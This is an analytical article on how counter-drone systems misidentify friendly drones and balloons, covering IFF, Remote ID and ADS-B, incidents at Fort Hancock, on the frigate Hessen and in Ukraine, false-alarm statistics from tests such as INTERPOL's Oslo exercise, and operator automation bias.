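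That estimate leaves out the encryption hardware. According to Defense Advancement's *Identification Friend or Foe & Mode 5 Combat ID for Military UAS*, a similar transponder, the ZPX-1, needs a separate module, the KIV-79, to use Mode 5. The same page recommends it for "Group 2 and larger" drones, which weigh more than about 20 pounds, far more than most quadcopters.

A certified military transponder can cost more than a cheap drone. Small drones also crash often, and an army that puts secret keys on them has to erase the keys after a crash and replace any that an enemy might have recovered. A drone fails the identification check in the same way whether its key has expired, it has no transponder, or its pilot has switched the transponder off to stay hidden.

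No general rule requires a civilian agency such as CBP to fit Mode 5 transponders to its quadcopters. AeroVironment's data sheet for LOCUST lists no interrogator, so the soldiers would have needed other equipment to query a transponder even if the CBP drone had carried one.

### Remote ID and aircraft broadcasts

A drone with Remote ID broadcasts a message about once a second, without being queried. The message contains an identification number, the drone's position, height and speed, and the location of its controller or take-off point. The drone sends it over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so nearby phones can often receive it. The FAA's Remote ID rule, adopted in 2021, covers most drones that owners have to register, including nearly all those above 250 grams.

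The FAA's Remote ID rule doesn't cover the armed forces' drones. Manufacturers may also build drones for the federal government without the broadcasting equipment, and the FAA can authorize other agencies to fly without it. Without these exemptions, a smuggler with a phone could see where the Border Patrol was flying and where the pilot was standing. But the exemptions also remove the signal from some of the drones that a military crew most needs to recognize.

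Remote ID has other weaknesses as a substitute for IFF. The number it broadcasts doesn't show whether a drone is friendly, so a crew needs a list of friendly numbers or quick access to the registration records. Hills can block the signal, and distance can make it too weak to receive. The messages are not encrypted and usually carry no proof of who sent them, so a hostile pilot can copy a friendly drone's number.

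The absence of a Remote ID signal can even be evidence that a drone is friendly. Many shop-bought drones broadcast automatically, and a cartel may leave the feature on. Suppose half of hostile drones broadcast but, because of the exemptions, only 30% of friendly ones do. Then 70% of friendly drones are silent, compared with 50% of hostile ones, so silence raises the probability that a drone is friendly.

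ADS-B, the position broadcast that airliners use, has a much longer range. An aircraft works out its position from satellite navigation and transmits it about once a second, along with its identity, height and speed. Since 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B in most busy US airspace. But FAA rules generally forbid small drones from transmitting it without permission, because thousands of them could crowd the frequency. A 2019 rule change let government aircraft switch it off during sensitive missions that broadcasting would compromise.

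Defense Advancement lists a 50-gram transponder with ADS-B that uses 1.5 watts and is small enough for the smallest military class of drone. But ADS-B is unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can fake its signals, and jamming satellite navigation can remove or corrupt the positions it reports. The laser that the military tested at White Sands did not fire when it detected aircraft signals. If those signals were ADS-B or similar, that safeguard probably would not have protected a small CBP drone.

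### Shared positions and flight plans

Even a drone that transmits only over its control link usually reports its position to its pilot. The pilot's equipment can send that position over a network to other units, whose software compares it with their radar tracks. This adds no weight to the drone, and encryption can hide the positions from outsiders.

Delta, Ukraine's online battlefield map, has a layer for tracking and managing the country's own drones. This could reduce friendly fire, according to *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони*, the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's summary of Business Insider reporting. The layer works only while units stay connected and keep their entries current. If a drone flies at 15 metres a second and the map is 30 seconds behind, the drone may be 450 metres from its marked position. When several drones share that space, software may label the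 wrong one friendly.

Agencies must also be willing to share the data, and their networks must be compatible. At Fort Hancock, CBP would have had to send the useful information to the soldiers, but the Pentagon's December 2025 guidance allowed sharing in the opposite direction.

A flight plan filed in advance gives a drone's route, height and time. It works even if the drone sends no signals, and the weapon crew can read it hours before the drone appears on radar. Ukrainian operators sometimes message neighbouring units to agree on a safe time and direction for a flight. But the message may not reach the weapon crew, and secret flights may be left out. A drone may also stray from its route, as the government's own drones reportedly did around El Paso.

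### What silence proves

Military Embedded Systems quotes a tempting rule for drones that don't identify themselves: "If it ain't ours, it must be theirs." How often the rule is right depends mainly on how many friendly drones respond when asked to identify themselves.

Let *p* be the share of nearby drones that are friendly and *r* the share of friendly drones that reply. If all other drones are hostile and none of them ever replies, the probability that a silent drone is friendly is

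P(friendly | silent) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

| Friendly drones that reply | Silent drone is friendly, if half of nearby drones are friendly | Silent drone is friendly, if 90% are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Failure to reply to an identification request is strong evidence that a drone is hostile only when nearly all friendly drones reply. If half of the drones are friendly, 60% of those reply, and hostile drones never do, then 29% of the silent drones fired at would be friendly. If 99% of friendly drones reply, that figure falls to about 1%.

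A high reply rate is hard to achieve because five conditions must hold at once. The drone must have a transponder, the pilot must have switched it on, the key must be current, the signals must get through in both directions, and the crew must have a working interrogator. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of friendly drones reply. If a drone is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, 18% of silent drones are then friendly. For 99% of friendly drones to reply, each condition would have to hold about 99.8% of the time.

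The formula also leaves out neutral drones, such as those flown by hobbyists, farmers and television crews, which don't carry military IFF. If a third of the drones nearby are friendly, a third neutral and a third hostile, and 99% of the friendly ones reply, a silent drone is hostile only about half the time, and raising the reply rate to 100% would hardly change that.

### The missing notice at Fort Hancock

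The same arithmetic applies to flight notices at Fort Hancock, where CBP reportedly had not told the military about its flight. How strongly a missing notice suggests that a drone is hostile depends on how often CBP announced its flights to the soldiers on that stretch of border, and no public account includes that figure.

According to DroneXL, a Homeland Security official told Congress that hostile organizations had flown about 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the first half of 2024. Spread evenly over roughly 2,000 miles, that would be almost four a day on a 50-mile stretch, though some may have stayed over Mexico. If CBP flew equally often there, a drone would be as likely to be friendly as hostile before any other evidence. A drone without a notice would then be friendly 29% of the time if CBP announced 60% of its flights, and 50% of the time if it announced none.

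The soldiers may have assumed a different reply rate. If they believed CBP announced 99% of its flights, they would have put the chance of hitting a friendly drone at about 1%. If CBP in fact announced none, the chance was 50%, and the soldiers would have reasoned soundly from badly wrong information.

According to the joint statement, the drone was "operating within military airspace", which may explain part of the decision. Most hobbyists stay out of restricted airspace, so an unannounced drone there is more suspicious. But it could also belong to another government agency that believes it has a right to be there.

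One missing notice doesn't prove DroneXL's conclusion that a process for keeping friendly aircraft safe "simply doesn't exist" on the border, because CBP may have announced other flights. Laser Wars' *The US Military's First Confirmed Laser Kill* blames agencies that coordinate slowly when drones leave only seconds to decide. That fairly describes an unexpected attack, but CBP knew about its own flight before launch, so it had more time to tell the soldiers than they may have had to ask whose drone it was.

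### The frigate *Hessen*

In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two SM-2 missiles at a US MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone, over the Red Sea. Both missed. The frigate had just arrived to protect merchant ships from drone and missile attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen.

The crew had tried to identify the aircraft. According to a briefing to the German parliament quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire* (2024), an identification call failed, and the frigate then informed allied ships and aircraft before firing. The article adds that the crew asked both the EU mission and the US-led coalition about the drone, without result. Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024) also reports a query to nearby allies, and says the drone was flying with its transponder off.

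Accounts differ on when the German frigate fired on the MQ-9. The briefing gives 24 February, marineforum the night of the 25th, and The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* the 26th, while US officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine it was the 27th. The 26th is the most likely, because marineforum and The War Zone both place the mistake the day before the frigate shot down two Houthi drones, and a US military update supports the 27th as the date it shot them down.

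It is also unclear why nobody recognized the Reaper. A US official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was flying for Operation Prosperity Guardian, the US-led coalition. If so, the coalition failed to identify its own drone in time. But The War Zone cites a report in the German magazine *Spiegel* that the Reaper belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation. If that is correct, the coalition's staff may not have known about it. marineforum hints at the same explanation and says US ships in some operations do not share their data-link picture with allies outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries.

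The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* reports that the German mission was outside the US-led command and communications structure. The Pentagon's spokesman said he understood that the two missions coordinated daily. Daily coordination may be enough for planned patrols but not for a secret flight or a change of route.

Failing several checks can be weaker evidence that a drone is hostile than it seems, because the failures can share a cause. For example, a friendly drone on a secret flight may have its transponder off, and allies may not recognize it. Suppose that transponders, radio calls and queries to allies each identify 90% of friendly drones, and that a drone is equally likely to be friendly or hostile before the checks. If the failures are independent, only one friendly drone in 1,000 fails all three checks, and a drone that does so is friendly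 about 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of friendly flights are secret and always fail every check, that probability rises to almost 5%.

The Reaper was also flying past the frigate rather than straight at it, at less than 500 kilometres an hour, according to marineforum. This was some reason to doubt that it was hostile, although a hostile drone might also fly past a ship to observe it. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the crew had acted in line with its rules of engagement. Every attempt to identify the Reaper had failed, and it survived because the frigate missed it. The misses were due to a fault in one of the ship's radars, according to the briefing.

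### Losses in Ukraine and the Iran war

A month before the *Hessen* incident, a hostile drone killed US troops at the Tower 22 base in Jordan. According to preliminary accounts reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone. In Ukraine, by contrast, soldiers under constant drone attack often fire at whatever comes close.

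Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of drones and weapons, told Business Insider that friendly fire and friendly jamming are among the main causes of equipment losses at the front. Nobody has published a total for these losses. His company sells replacements for lost drones, but soldiers described the same problem. Some soldiers cut the optical fibres of drones they cannot identify, with scissors, knives or their bare hands.

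Some of these losses are not mistakes about identity. Rozhkov argued that it may be better to shoot down something resembling a drone if it is flying at you from less than 100 metres away. A soldier who does so may know that the drone could be friendly but judge that waiting is riskier. IFF could help only if the soldier had an interrogator and time to use it.

Jamming can also make a friendly drone behave like a hostile one. *«Вогонь по своїх»*, a report by the Donbas news site Новини Донбасу, describes how this happened to a Switchblade 600, a US-made attack drone in Ukrainian service. Ukrainian jamming cut off the drone's controls while it was flying to a target. It flew to a fallback point and circled near Ukrainian positions, where a monitoring system marked it as hostile. A Ukrainian crew then mistook it for a Russian V2U and destroyed it with interceptor drones.

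Serhiy Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian specialist in communications and electronic warfare who gave this account, said that interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target while their commanders demand immediate results. He adds in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* that pilots often hesitate to attack unfamiliar aircraft. The crew that destroyed the Switchblade was also working with a false label on the monitoring system.

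Russian units reportedly have similar trouble. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* relays a Moscow Times report that mobile fire groups often don't know the routes of friendly drones, and that soldiers pass off the wreckage of those they shoot down as Ukrainian to collect rewards. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with a reason to make Russian troops look bad, but the incentive it describes is plausible. If soldiers earn money for each hostile drone they shoot down, the official count may include some friendly ones.

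In the 2026 war with Iran, reports of friendly drone losses are few and mostly second-hand. Mail.ru's *CBS*, a Russian summary of a CBS News report from early March, says that Qatari forces probably shot down one US MQ-9 by mistake and that an investigation was continuing. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Loses About a Dozen MQ-9 Reaper Drones in Iran Operations* says The Wall Street Journal reported that a Gulf partner had accidentally shot down at least one. Both reports may refer to the same aircraft.

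The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, counts at least 45 MQ-9s lost but attributes none of the losses to friendly fire. Even if one loss was a mistake, dividing it by 45 (about 2%) would not give a usable error rate, because the cause of most losses is not public and the count leaves out the friendly drones that allied air defences correctly left alone.

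Friendly fire against crewed aircraft is better documented. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on 2 March, local time, during an Iranian attack by aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, which commands US forces in the region, was still investigating the cause when it announced the losses. Fighters of this kind normally carry IFF transponders, so the losses suggest that transponders alone may not protect drones.

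### New transponders for small drones

The US Navy is paying for a smaller IFF system for smaller drones. Navy STP (2026), a publication of the Navy's small-business technology programme, lists about $48.6 million for R-Cubed Engineering to develop a miniature transponder and encryption unit. The aims include preventing friendly fire and strengthening defences against hostile drones. Making both parts smaller would address a weakness of current equipment, but it wouldn't help a civilian agency without access to the encryption keys.

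In April 2026, the Army awarded a larger contract, worth up to $248.5 million over ten years, for Sagetech's AN/APX-128 transponder. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026), the device broadcasts encrypted position and speed data among friendly aircraft, using a form of Mode 5 called Level 2-B. With suitable receivers and the right keys, laser crews could use such broadcasts to identify friendly drones without querying each one. But the Army describes the transponder as equipment for its aircraft and does not mention small quadcopters.

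Public test results are scarce. Certification shows that a transponder meets the technical standard and works with NATO equipment, but it doesn't measure how often small drones would reply to a real crew in hilly country or under jamming. The Army's announcement gives no figure for this. A trial could measure it by flying friendly drones on ordinary missions and counting how often they fail to reply. To show with 95% confidence that the reply rate is at least 99%, testers would need about 300 independent attempts with no failures.

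## How often these systems are wrong

People who test counter-drone systems calculate error rates by dividing the number of mistakes by different totals. Suppose sensors follow 1,000 tracks over 100 hours, and 50 of those tracks are hostile drones. The system reports 95% of the hostile drones and wrongly reports 5% of the other 950 tracks as hostile, which gives about 47 true alarms and 47 false ones. The crew then fires on every true alarm and on one in ten false alarms.

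| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Hostile drones reported ÷ all hostile drones | 95% |
| False-alarm rate per object | Harmless objects reported as hostile ÷ all harmless objects | 5% |
| False-alarm rate per hour | Harmless objects reported as hostile ÷ hours of watching | About one every two hours |
| Precision | Hostile drones reported ÷ all alarms | 50% |
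| Wrongful engagements per shot | Shots at objects that were not hostile ÷ all shots | 9% |

All five figures describe the same system over the same 100 hours, so a salesman who quotes the 95% and a critic who quotes the 50% are both telling the truth. The worst misreading is to take the 5% as the chance that a given alarm is false, because that chance is 50%.

Converting one error figure into another requires facts about the site and the crew. A system that gives ten false alarms an hour misreports 10% of harmless objects if 100 pass in that hour, but 0.1% if 10,000 pass. Benchmark scores for camera software are also hard to convert, because most of them count boxes drawn around objects in video frames.

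### How the base rate changes the answer

Half of the alarms in the example are wrong because harmless objects outnumber hostile drones by 19 to 1. The system is 19 times as likely to report a hostile drone as a harmless object (95% against 5%), so the two ratios cancel out. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate per object, then

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

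| Share of tracks that are hostile drones | True alarms per 1,000 tracks | False alarms per 1,000 tracks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The equipment is the same in every row. A demonstration in which soldiers launch drones over an empty field resembles the top row or does better. A quiet stretch of desert, where nearly all the tracks are birds, balloons and friendly drones, may be closer to the bottom row.

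A weapon that reduces hostile flights can therefore make its own alarms less reliable. Officials reported a 75% decline in drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley. If hostile flights in the example fell by that much and nothing else changed, precision would drop from 50% to 20%. A crew that learned how far to trust the alarms before the decline would then trust them too much.

Reducing false alarms raises precision, the share of alerts that are correct, far more than detecting more hostile drones does. If 5% of tracks are hostile, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 50% to 51%, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% increases it to 83%. To reach 95% precision, the system could mistake no more than 0.26% of harmless objects for hostile drones, or 0.05% if only 1% of tracks were hostile.

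A false-alarm rate as low as 0.05% is hard to prove. To show it with 95% confidence, testers would have to present the system with about 6,000 harmless objects in a row without a false alarm. Most trials focus on whether the system can find drones.

### The FAA's trials and other US tests

The FAA has tested drone detectors at airports on a large scale but has published little about how often they were wrong. It ran the tests with other agencies from February 2016 to December 2017, at airports in Atlantic City, New York, Denver and Dallas-Fort Worth. In a letter to airports, the FAA (2018) warned that many people were needed to run the equipment and sort out false positives, such as other moving objects mistaken for drones. It judged the technology not ready for civil airports.

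*Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) describes a later, much bigger programme, in which a fleet of 42 drones made 14,772 flights at five airports. The FAA evaluated 21 technologies for detecting drones and nine for stopping them. The presentation gives success rates of 62% for detection and 33% for stopping drones, but these are the shares of technologies that completed the programme, not measures of accuracy. Vendors dropped out mainly because of radio-frequency problems or poor performance.

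The FAA was still analysing how well the equipment had worked, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*. If the flights were split evenly, each detection technology would have about 700, enough to measure a detection rate near 95% to within about 2 percentage points. But calculating a false-alarm rate per object also requires a count of the birds, aeroplanes and other harmless objects that passed, which the presentation doesn't include.

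In April 2025 an FAA research centre flew more than 100 home-built and commercial drones at Cape May, New Jersey. The FAA said in a video that the equipment had detected and identified all of them, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. If a single device found 100 drones out of 100, its true detection rate is very probably above 97%. But the FAA may have meant that at least one device found each drone, a much easier test. Sensors and Systems reported that the organizers promised to publish their findings later.

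FAA's *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (2026) describes a week of trials in July 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, led by the Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for airport security. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force has also run wide-scale tests, according to *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026). No false-alarm rate from either effort seems to be public.

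A photograph with Vincent's article shows an airman in Wyoming piloting a drone that carried balloons as targets, so that operators could practise finding, tracking and engaging something in the air. The practice is cheap and useful for marksmanship, but operators are always meant to shoot the balloon, so it doesn't test whether they can tell a harmless object from a hostile drone.

### INTERPOL's exercise at Oslo airport

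The most useful public figures on false alarms come from INTERPOL (2022). INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's main airport over three days in September 2021, while airliners kept taking off and landing. They compared each drone's flight log with a recording of the operator's screen. The report gives each system a code name to keep its maker anonymous.

INTERPOL deducted three points from a system's score for every false positive, so dividing the penalty points by three gives the number of false positives. The table shows the total for each kind of system. It leaves out three sets of results that look like copying errors because they repeat figures from another system or test.

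| Kind of system | Tests | Total minutes | False positives | False positives per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sensors, which emit nothing | 20 | 159 | 19 | 7 |
| Radar, in one case with a camera | 8 | 58 | 25 | 26 |
| Several sensors combined | 15 | 113 | 11 | 6 |

The systems in the radar test found the drone every time, taking between 19 and 106 seconds. They also produced three false positives for every drone they found.

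That ratio depends on the test, which put one drone in the air every few minutes. Real drones were much less frequent around Oslo airport, where police equipment detected 125 drone flights in one July, apparently that of 2021, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). That is about four a day. A radar with 26 false positives an hour would produce more than 600 a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be for real drones. At the combined systems' rate of false positives, about 3% would be.

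These estimates are probably too pessimistic. The suppliers had only nine hours to set up at an unfamiliar airport, and many wanted longer. It rained during the radar test. Some false positives may have been marks that vanished in seconds, which a trained operator would ignore. On the other hand, the makers' staff ran the equipment, and the drones were unmodified models from DJI, the most popular brand. INTERPOL acknowledges that custom-built drones might have given different results.

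The tests were also too short to measure any one system's false-alarm rate. One passive system produced 11 false positives on a single flight of under nine minutes and only one on its other two flights. Five of the seven passive systems produced none, but most of them were tested for only 24 minutes. A system that averaged seven false positives an hour would have about a 6% chance of producing none in 24 minutes.

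INTERPOL's scoring system penalized false positives lightly. A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone, so it could produce 16 false positives on the same flight and still have a net score of two points. This weighting is odd for a test meant to help officials decide when to close an airport, since the report suggests that a false positive could be as serious as a real drone.

The exercise is less useful for understanding the Texas mistakes. The report does not specify what the false positives were, so the number of balloons among them is unknown. The test also did not measure whether a system could identify whose drone it had detected. A system got full marks for reporting a police drone as a drone, which would not have helped at Fort Hancock.

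### A common test method, and the makers' claims

INTERPOL was also a partner in COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project to make such tests comparable. The project's method became CWA 18150, which CEN, one of Europe's standards bodies, sets out in *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024). A CWA is an agreement among workshop participants and carries less weight than a full European standard.

The test method in CEN-CENELEC (2024) covers detection, tracking and identification. Testers put every system through the same scenarios, including prisons, airports and border security, so that buyers can compare the results. A maker that cites the method would still have to publish its system's score to show how well it performs. Scenarios for a border laser would also need to include foil balloons and unannounced friendly drones.

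Geert De Cubber, who heads a robotics unit at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Janes that the project was needed because several companies claimed to detect 90% or 95% of drones, but without a standard test "these performance claims are worthless". Even an accurate detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, since a system could detect 100% of drones by reporting every object in the sky as a drone, including birds and balloons.

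The maker of EnforceAir, a system that detects drones by their radio signals, said in an announcement carried by PR Newswire that the system had detected several drones at the Oslo exercise without false positives. This is plausible, since five passive systems had no recorded false positives there. But INTERPOL used code names for the systems, so outsiders can't check which results belong to EnforceAir, and a short test without false positives is weak evidence of how a system would perform over a year of use.

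### What share of objects are hostile drones?

The base rate for a stretch of the Texas border has to come from records of what people and sensors have found in the air, because no test can supply it. One source is AARO, the Pentagon office that examines unexplained sightings. Its director, Kosloski (2024), reported to senators that balloons accounted for 75% of its closed cases from 1996 to October 2024, drones for 16% and birds for 6%.

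AARO's figures don't show that balloons outnumber drones by almost five to one. People send AARO only what puzzles them, so a drone that a pilot recognizes at once is not counted. Most reports also remain unresolved. AARO's *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024) records 757 new reports and 118 resolved cases for a period of just over a year. NewsNation's *Annual UFO report attributes most cases to common objects* adds that 444 cases were archived for lack of data, though it counts only 49 resolved cases. If drones are harder to recognize than balloons in a poor recording, a larger share of the drone cases will be in the archive.

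The next year's figures show how much the result depends on AARO's methods. AARO's *FY2025 Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* counts 370 resolved cases. Using new modelling tools, the office attributed 238 of these to sunlight flaring off satellites, MeriTalk reported. That leaves at most 132 for balloons, or 36%, about half their earlier share. The share fell because AARO had found a way to close a backlog of satellite cases, not because there were half as many balloons. AARO archived 191 of the 319 new reports for lack of data, according to The Debrief.

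AARO's figures suggest that balloons regularly puzzle people who see them, but the figures can't be used to estimate the number of hostile drones near Fort Bliss.

AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* reports that the US Government Accountability Office found the FAA could not verify many of the drone sightings it received, partly because radar often does not record small drones. An unverified sighting may be a balloon, or it may be a drone that left before anyone could check. Counting all of these sightings as mistakes would overstate how often observers are wrong, and counting them all as drones would understate it.

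Sensors provide better evidence of how many drones are flying, but not of what their pilots intend. Police detected 125 flights around Oslo airport. Only two had approval, and dozens broke the rules by flying too close. INTERPOL believes that most drone incursions are unintentional. Counting all 123 unapproved flights as hostile would make the base rate of hostile drones far too high.

FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety Enforcement* (2024) reports that federal agencies detected 236 drones in restricted airspace around three Super Bowl football games between 2019 and 2021. The FAA opened 144 investigations and took legal action in 84 cases. The FBI opened six criminal investigations, about 2.5% of the detections, and prosecutors charged five people.

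On the generous assumption that those six drones were hostile and the rest were not, the system in the worked example would have a precision of about 33%, even with only drones in the air. Birds and balloons would lower it further. Some hostile pilots may have escaped, however, which would make the true share of hostile drones higher. The border is surely different, since smugglers have a reason to fly there every day, but the Super Bowls are a reason not to assume that every drone in restricted airspace is hostile.

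### Drone counts on the border

Officials told Congress in the summer of 2025 that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. The figure comes from *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. DroneXL's account of what seems to be the same testimony puts the detections in the first half of 2024 and attributes all the drones to hostile organizations. The AP version does not make that attribution and is safer to use.

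The 27,000 detections average about 4,500 a month, more than four times the 1,000 monthly incursions that General Guillot reported to lawmakers. Both counts may be right, because a drone hovering 400 metres inside Mexico can appear in the larger count without crossing the border. The larger count may also include drones belonging to American hobbyists or CBP, unless officials removed them.

Dividing one count by the other gives about 22%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of drones near the border that are hostile, because the counts cover different months. A drone that crosses the border may also be harmless, while a smuggler's lookout can use one to watch a patrol without flying it out of Mexico. Neither count includes balloons or birds, which a laser crew's sensors also pick up.

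The counts may also reflect the number of flights more than the number of separate drones. Colonel Felicio told CBS News that his soldiers sometimes see the same drones repeatedly. At one overlook, soldiers had tracked the same drone passing three times before the network's reporters arrived. If every drone appeared three times in the larger count, that count would represent only 9,000 drones.

The military stopped 300 drones in 2026 up to early September, or about 37 a month. If the traffic of 2024 had continued, that would be around 4% of incursions by Guillot's count and under 1% of detections by the other count. The military must therefore have let most drones go, either because it lacked the equipment, legal grounds or time to stop them, or because it judged them harmless. The published counts don't separate these reasons. The reasons matter because a crew that shoots only at its clearest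 cases will make fewer mistakes per shot than one that shoots at everything it can reach.

The 300 also can't be treated as 300 correct decisions, because nobody can examine a jammed drone that has flown home. A drone that returned after each jamming may have been counted several times.

### Two known errors and 11 claimed successes

The laser's public record on the border consists of two known errors in February 2026 and 11 claimed successes in August and September, which gives an error rate of 15%. That rate is very uncertain because the record includes so few shots. If every shot had the same independent chance of error, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from 2% to 45%.

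Even that range is too narrow, because the number of objects shot down is uncertain. If CBP shot down four objects, as a congressional aide suggested, and all were balloons, the error rate is five in 16, or 31%. If only one was a balloon and the others were cartel drones, the rate is two in 16, or 13%.

The two errors also became public in unusual ways. The public learned about the balloon after the FAA closed a city's airspace, and the CBP drone belonged to a government agency that could report it missing. A Mexican farmer or an American hobbyist whose drone vanished near the border might never learn why. If the military believed that such a drone belonged to a cartel, it would count the shot as a success. Two such mistakes among the other 11 would raise the error rate from 15% to 31%.

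The error rate may also have fallen over time, because different crews fired the shots and the August crews had more training and the safety agreement with the FAA. But even if all 11 shots in August and September were correct, the true error rate for those months could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

To show an error rate below 1%, the military would need about 300 shots in a row that it could prove were right. At the pace of those first ten days, that would take around nine months. Laser shots are easier to verify than jamming because the drone comes down. The drone that soldiers shot down for CBS News was still identifiable. For each shot, the task force could publish whether it recovered the wreck, what the object was and who owned it. Drones that fell in Mexico would be harder to check, and the military would have to list them as unknown.

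## What the human operator adds, and how operators fail

According to published accounts, people fired both of the Texas shots, so having a human in the loop did not by itself prevent either mistake. The Pentagon had reportedly allowed CBP to fire the first one, which gave at least two organizations a chance to ask what the object was.

An operator can use information that the sensors don't collect to catch errors that the software misses. For example, the operator may know that a town is holding a festival where families are releasing balloons. He or she can also look through binoculars, ask another unit what it sees, or say "I don't know". At Fort Hancock, a phone call to CBP could have settled whose drone it was.

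John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes automated engagement software as "brittle", meaning that it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He writes that operators are left to deal with the ambiguous cases, if they have the time and expertise.

A late human check reportedly stopped an armed boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells it in detail. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used an AI chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear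 weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Aircraft were already airborne when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. If the story is accurate, one person accepted the machine's answer and others later asked where it came from. They had much more time than a laser crew would. Even so, their check may not be reliable, because CNN's sources also described similar earlier errors, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

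### What a second check is worth

Suppose a counter-drone system wrongly flags 5% of harmless objects as hostile drones. If the operator wrongly confirms 10% of those, the system fires on 0.5% of all harmless objects. If the operator wrongly confirms 80%, it fires on 4%, eight times as many.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, 50 of them hostile drones. In that example, the system reports 95% of the hostile drones and the operator confirms all of those reports.

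| False alarms that the operator confirms | Harmless objects that get through | Wrongful engagements per 1,000 tracks | Share of shots that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 5 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 24 | 33% |
| 80% | 4% | 38 | 44% |
| 100% | 5% | 48 | 50% |

In the bottom row the operator approves everything, so the weapon makes exactly the mistakes it would make if it fired by itself.

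Rejecting more alarms doesn't help unless the operator can tell false alarms from true ones. An operator who rejects one alarm in five at random confirms 80% of the false alarms and 80% of the true ones. If half of the alarms are false, half of the shots are still wrong, and the crew also lets a fifth of the reported hostile drones go.

The operator's 10% error rate also has to be measured on the kind of objects the operator will see at the weapon. Testers might find that an operator working alone mistakes 10% of all harmless objects for drones. But the operator at a weapon sees mainly objects that the software has already mistaken for drones, and those may be the hardest to identify. Out of 1,000 harmless objects, the software mistakes 50 for drones. If the operator's errors are unrelated to the software's, the operator will mistake about five of those 50 for drones too. If a distant balloon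 is the same four-pixel blob to both, the operator could mistake all 50.

### Why operators agree with the machine

An operator adds least when looking at the same data as the software. If the screen shows only a symbol on a map, the operator can't use it to check the radar's classification, because the symbol only displays that classification. A camera provides separate evidence, but only once the object is close enough to have a recognizable shape.

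A label such as "drone" also changes the operator's task. Instead of working out what the object is, the operator may only look for a reason to disagree, and a blurred image seldom provides one. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, which can cause a wrongful engagement. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, which can cause a missed threat.

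Reliable machines can make operators' over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from over-trust when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut the system's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, and operators come to trust it so much that they confirm 80% of its false alarms instead of 10%. The share of harmless objects wrongly engaged then rises from 0.5% to 0.8%.

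Expecting an attack has a similar effect even without a label. An image that fits a balloon and a drone equally well should not change the operator's opinion. An operator who expects nine in ten contacts to be cartel drones will still be 90% sure after seeing it. If only one contact in five is really a cartel drone, the operator should be only 20% sure. The crews in Texas had good reason to expect drones, but official drone counts leave out balloons, so they don't show what share of contacts are drones.

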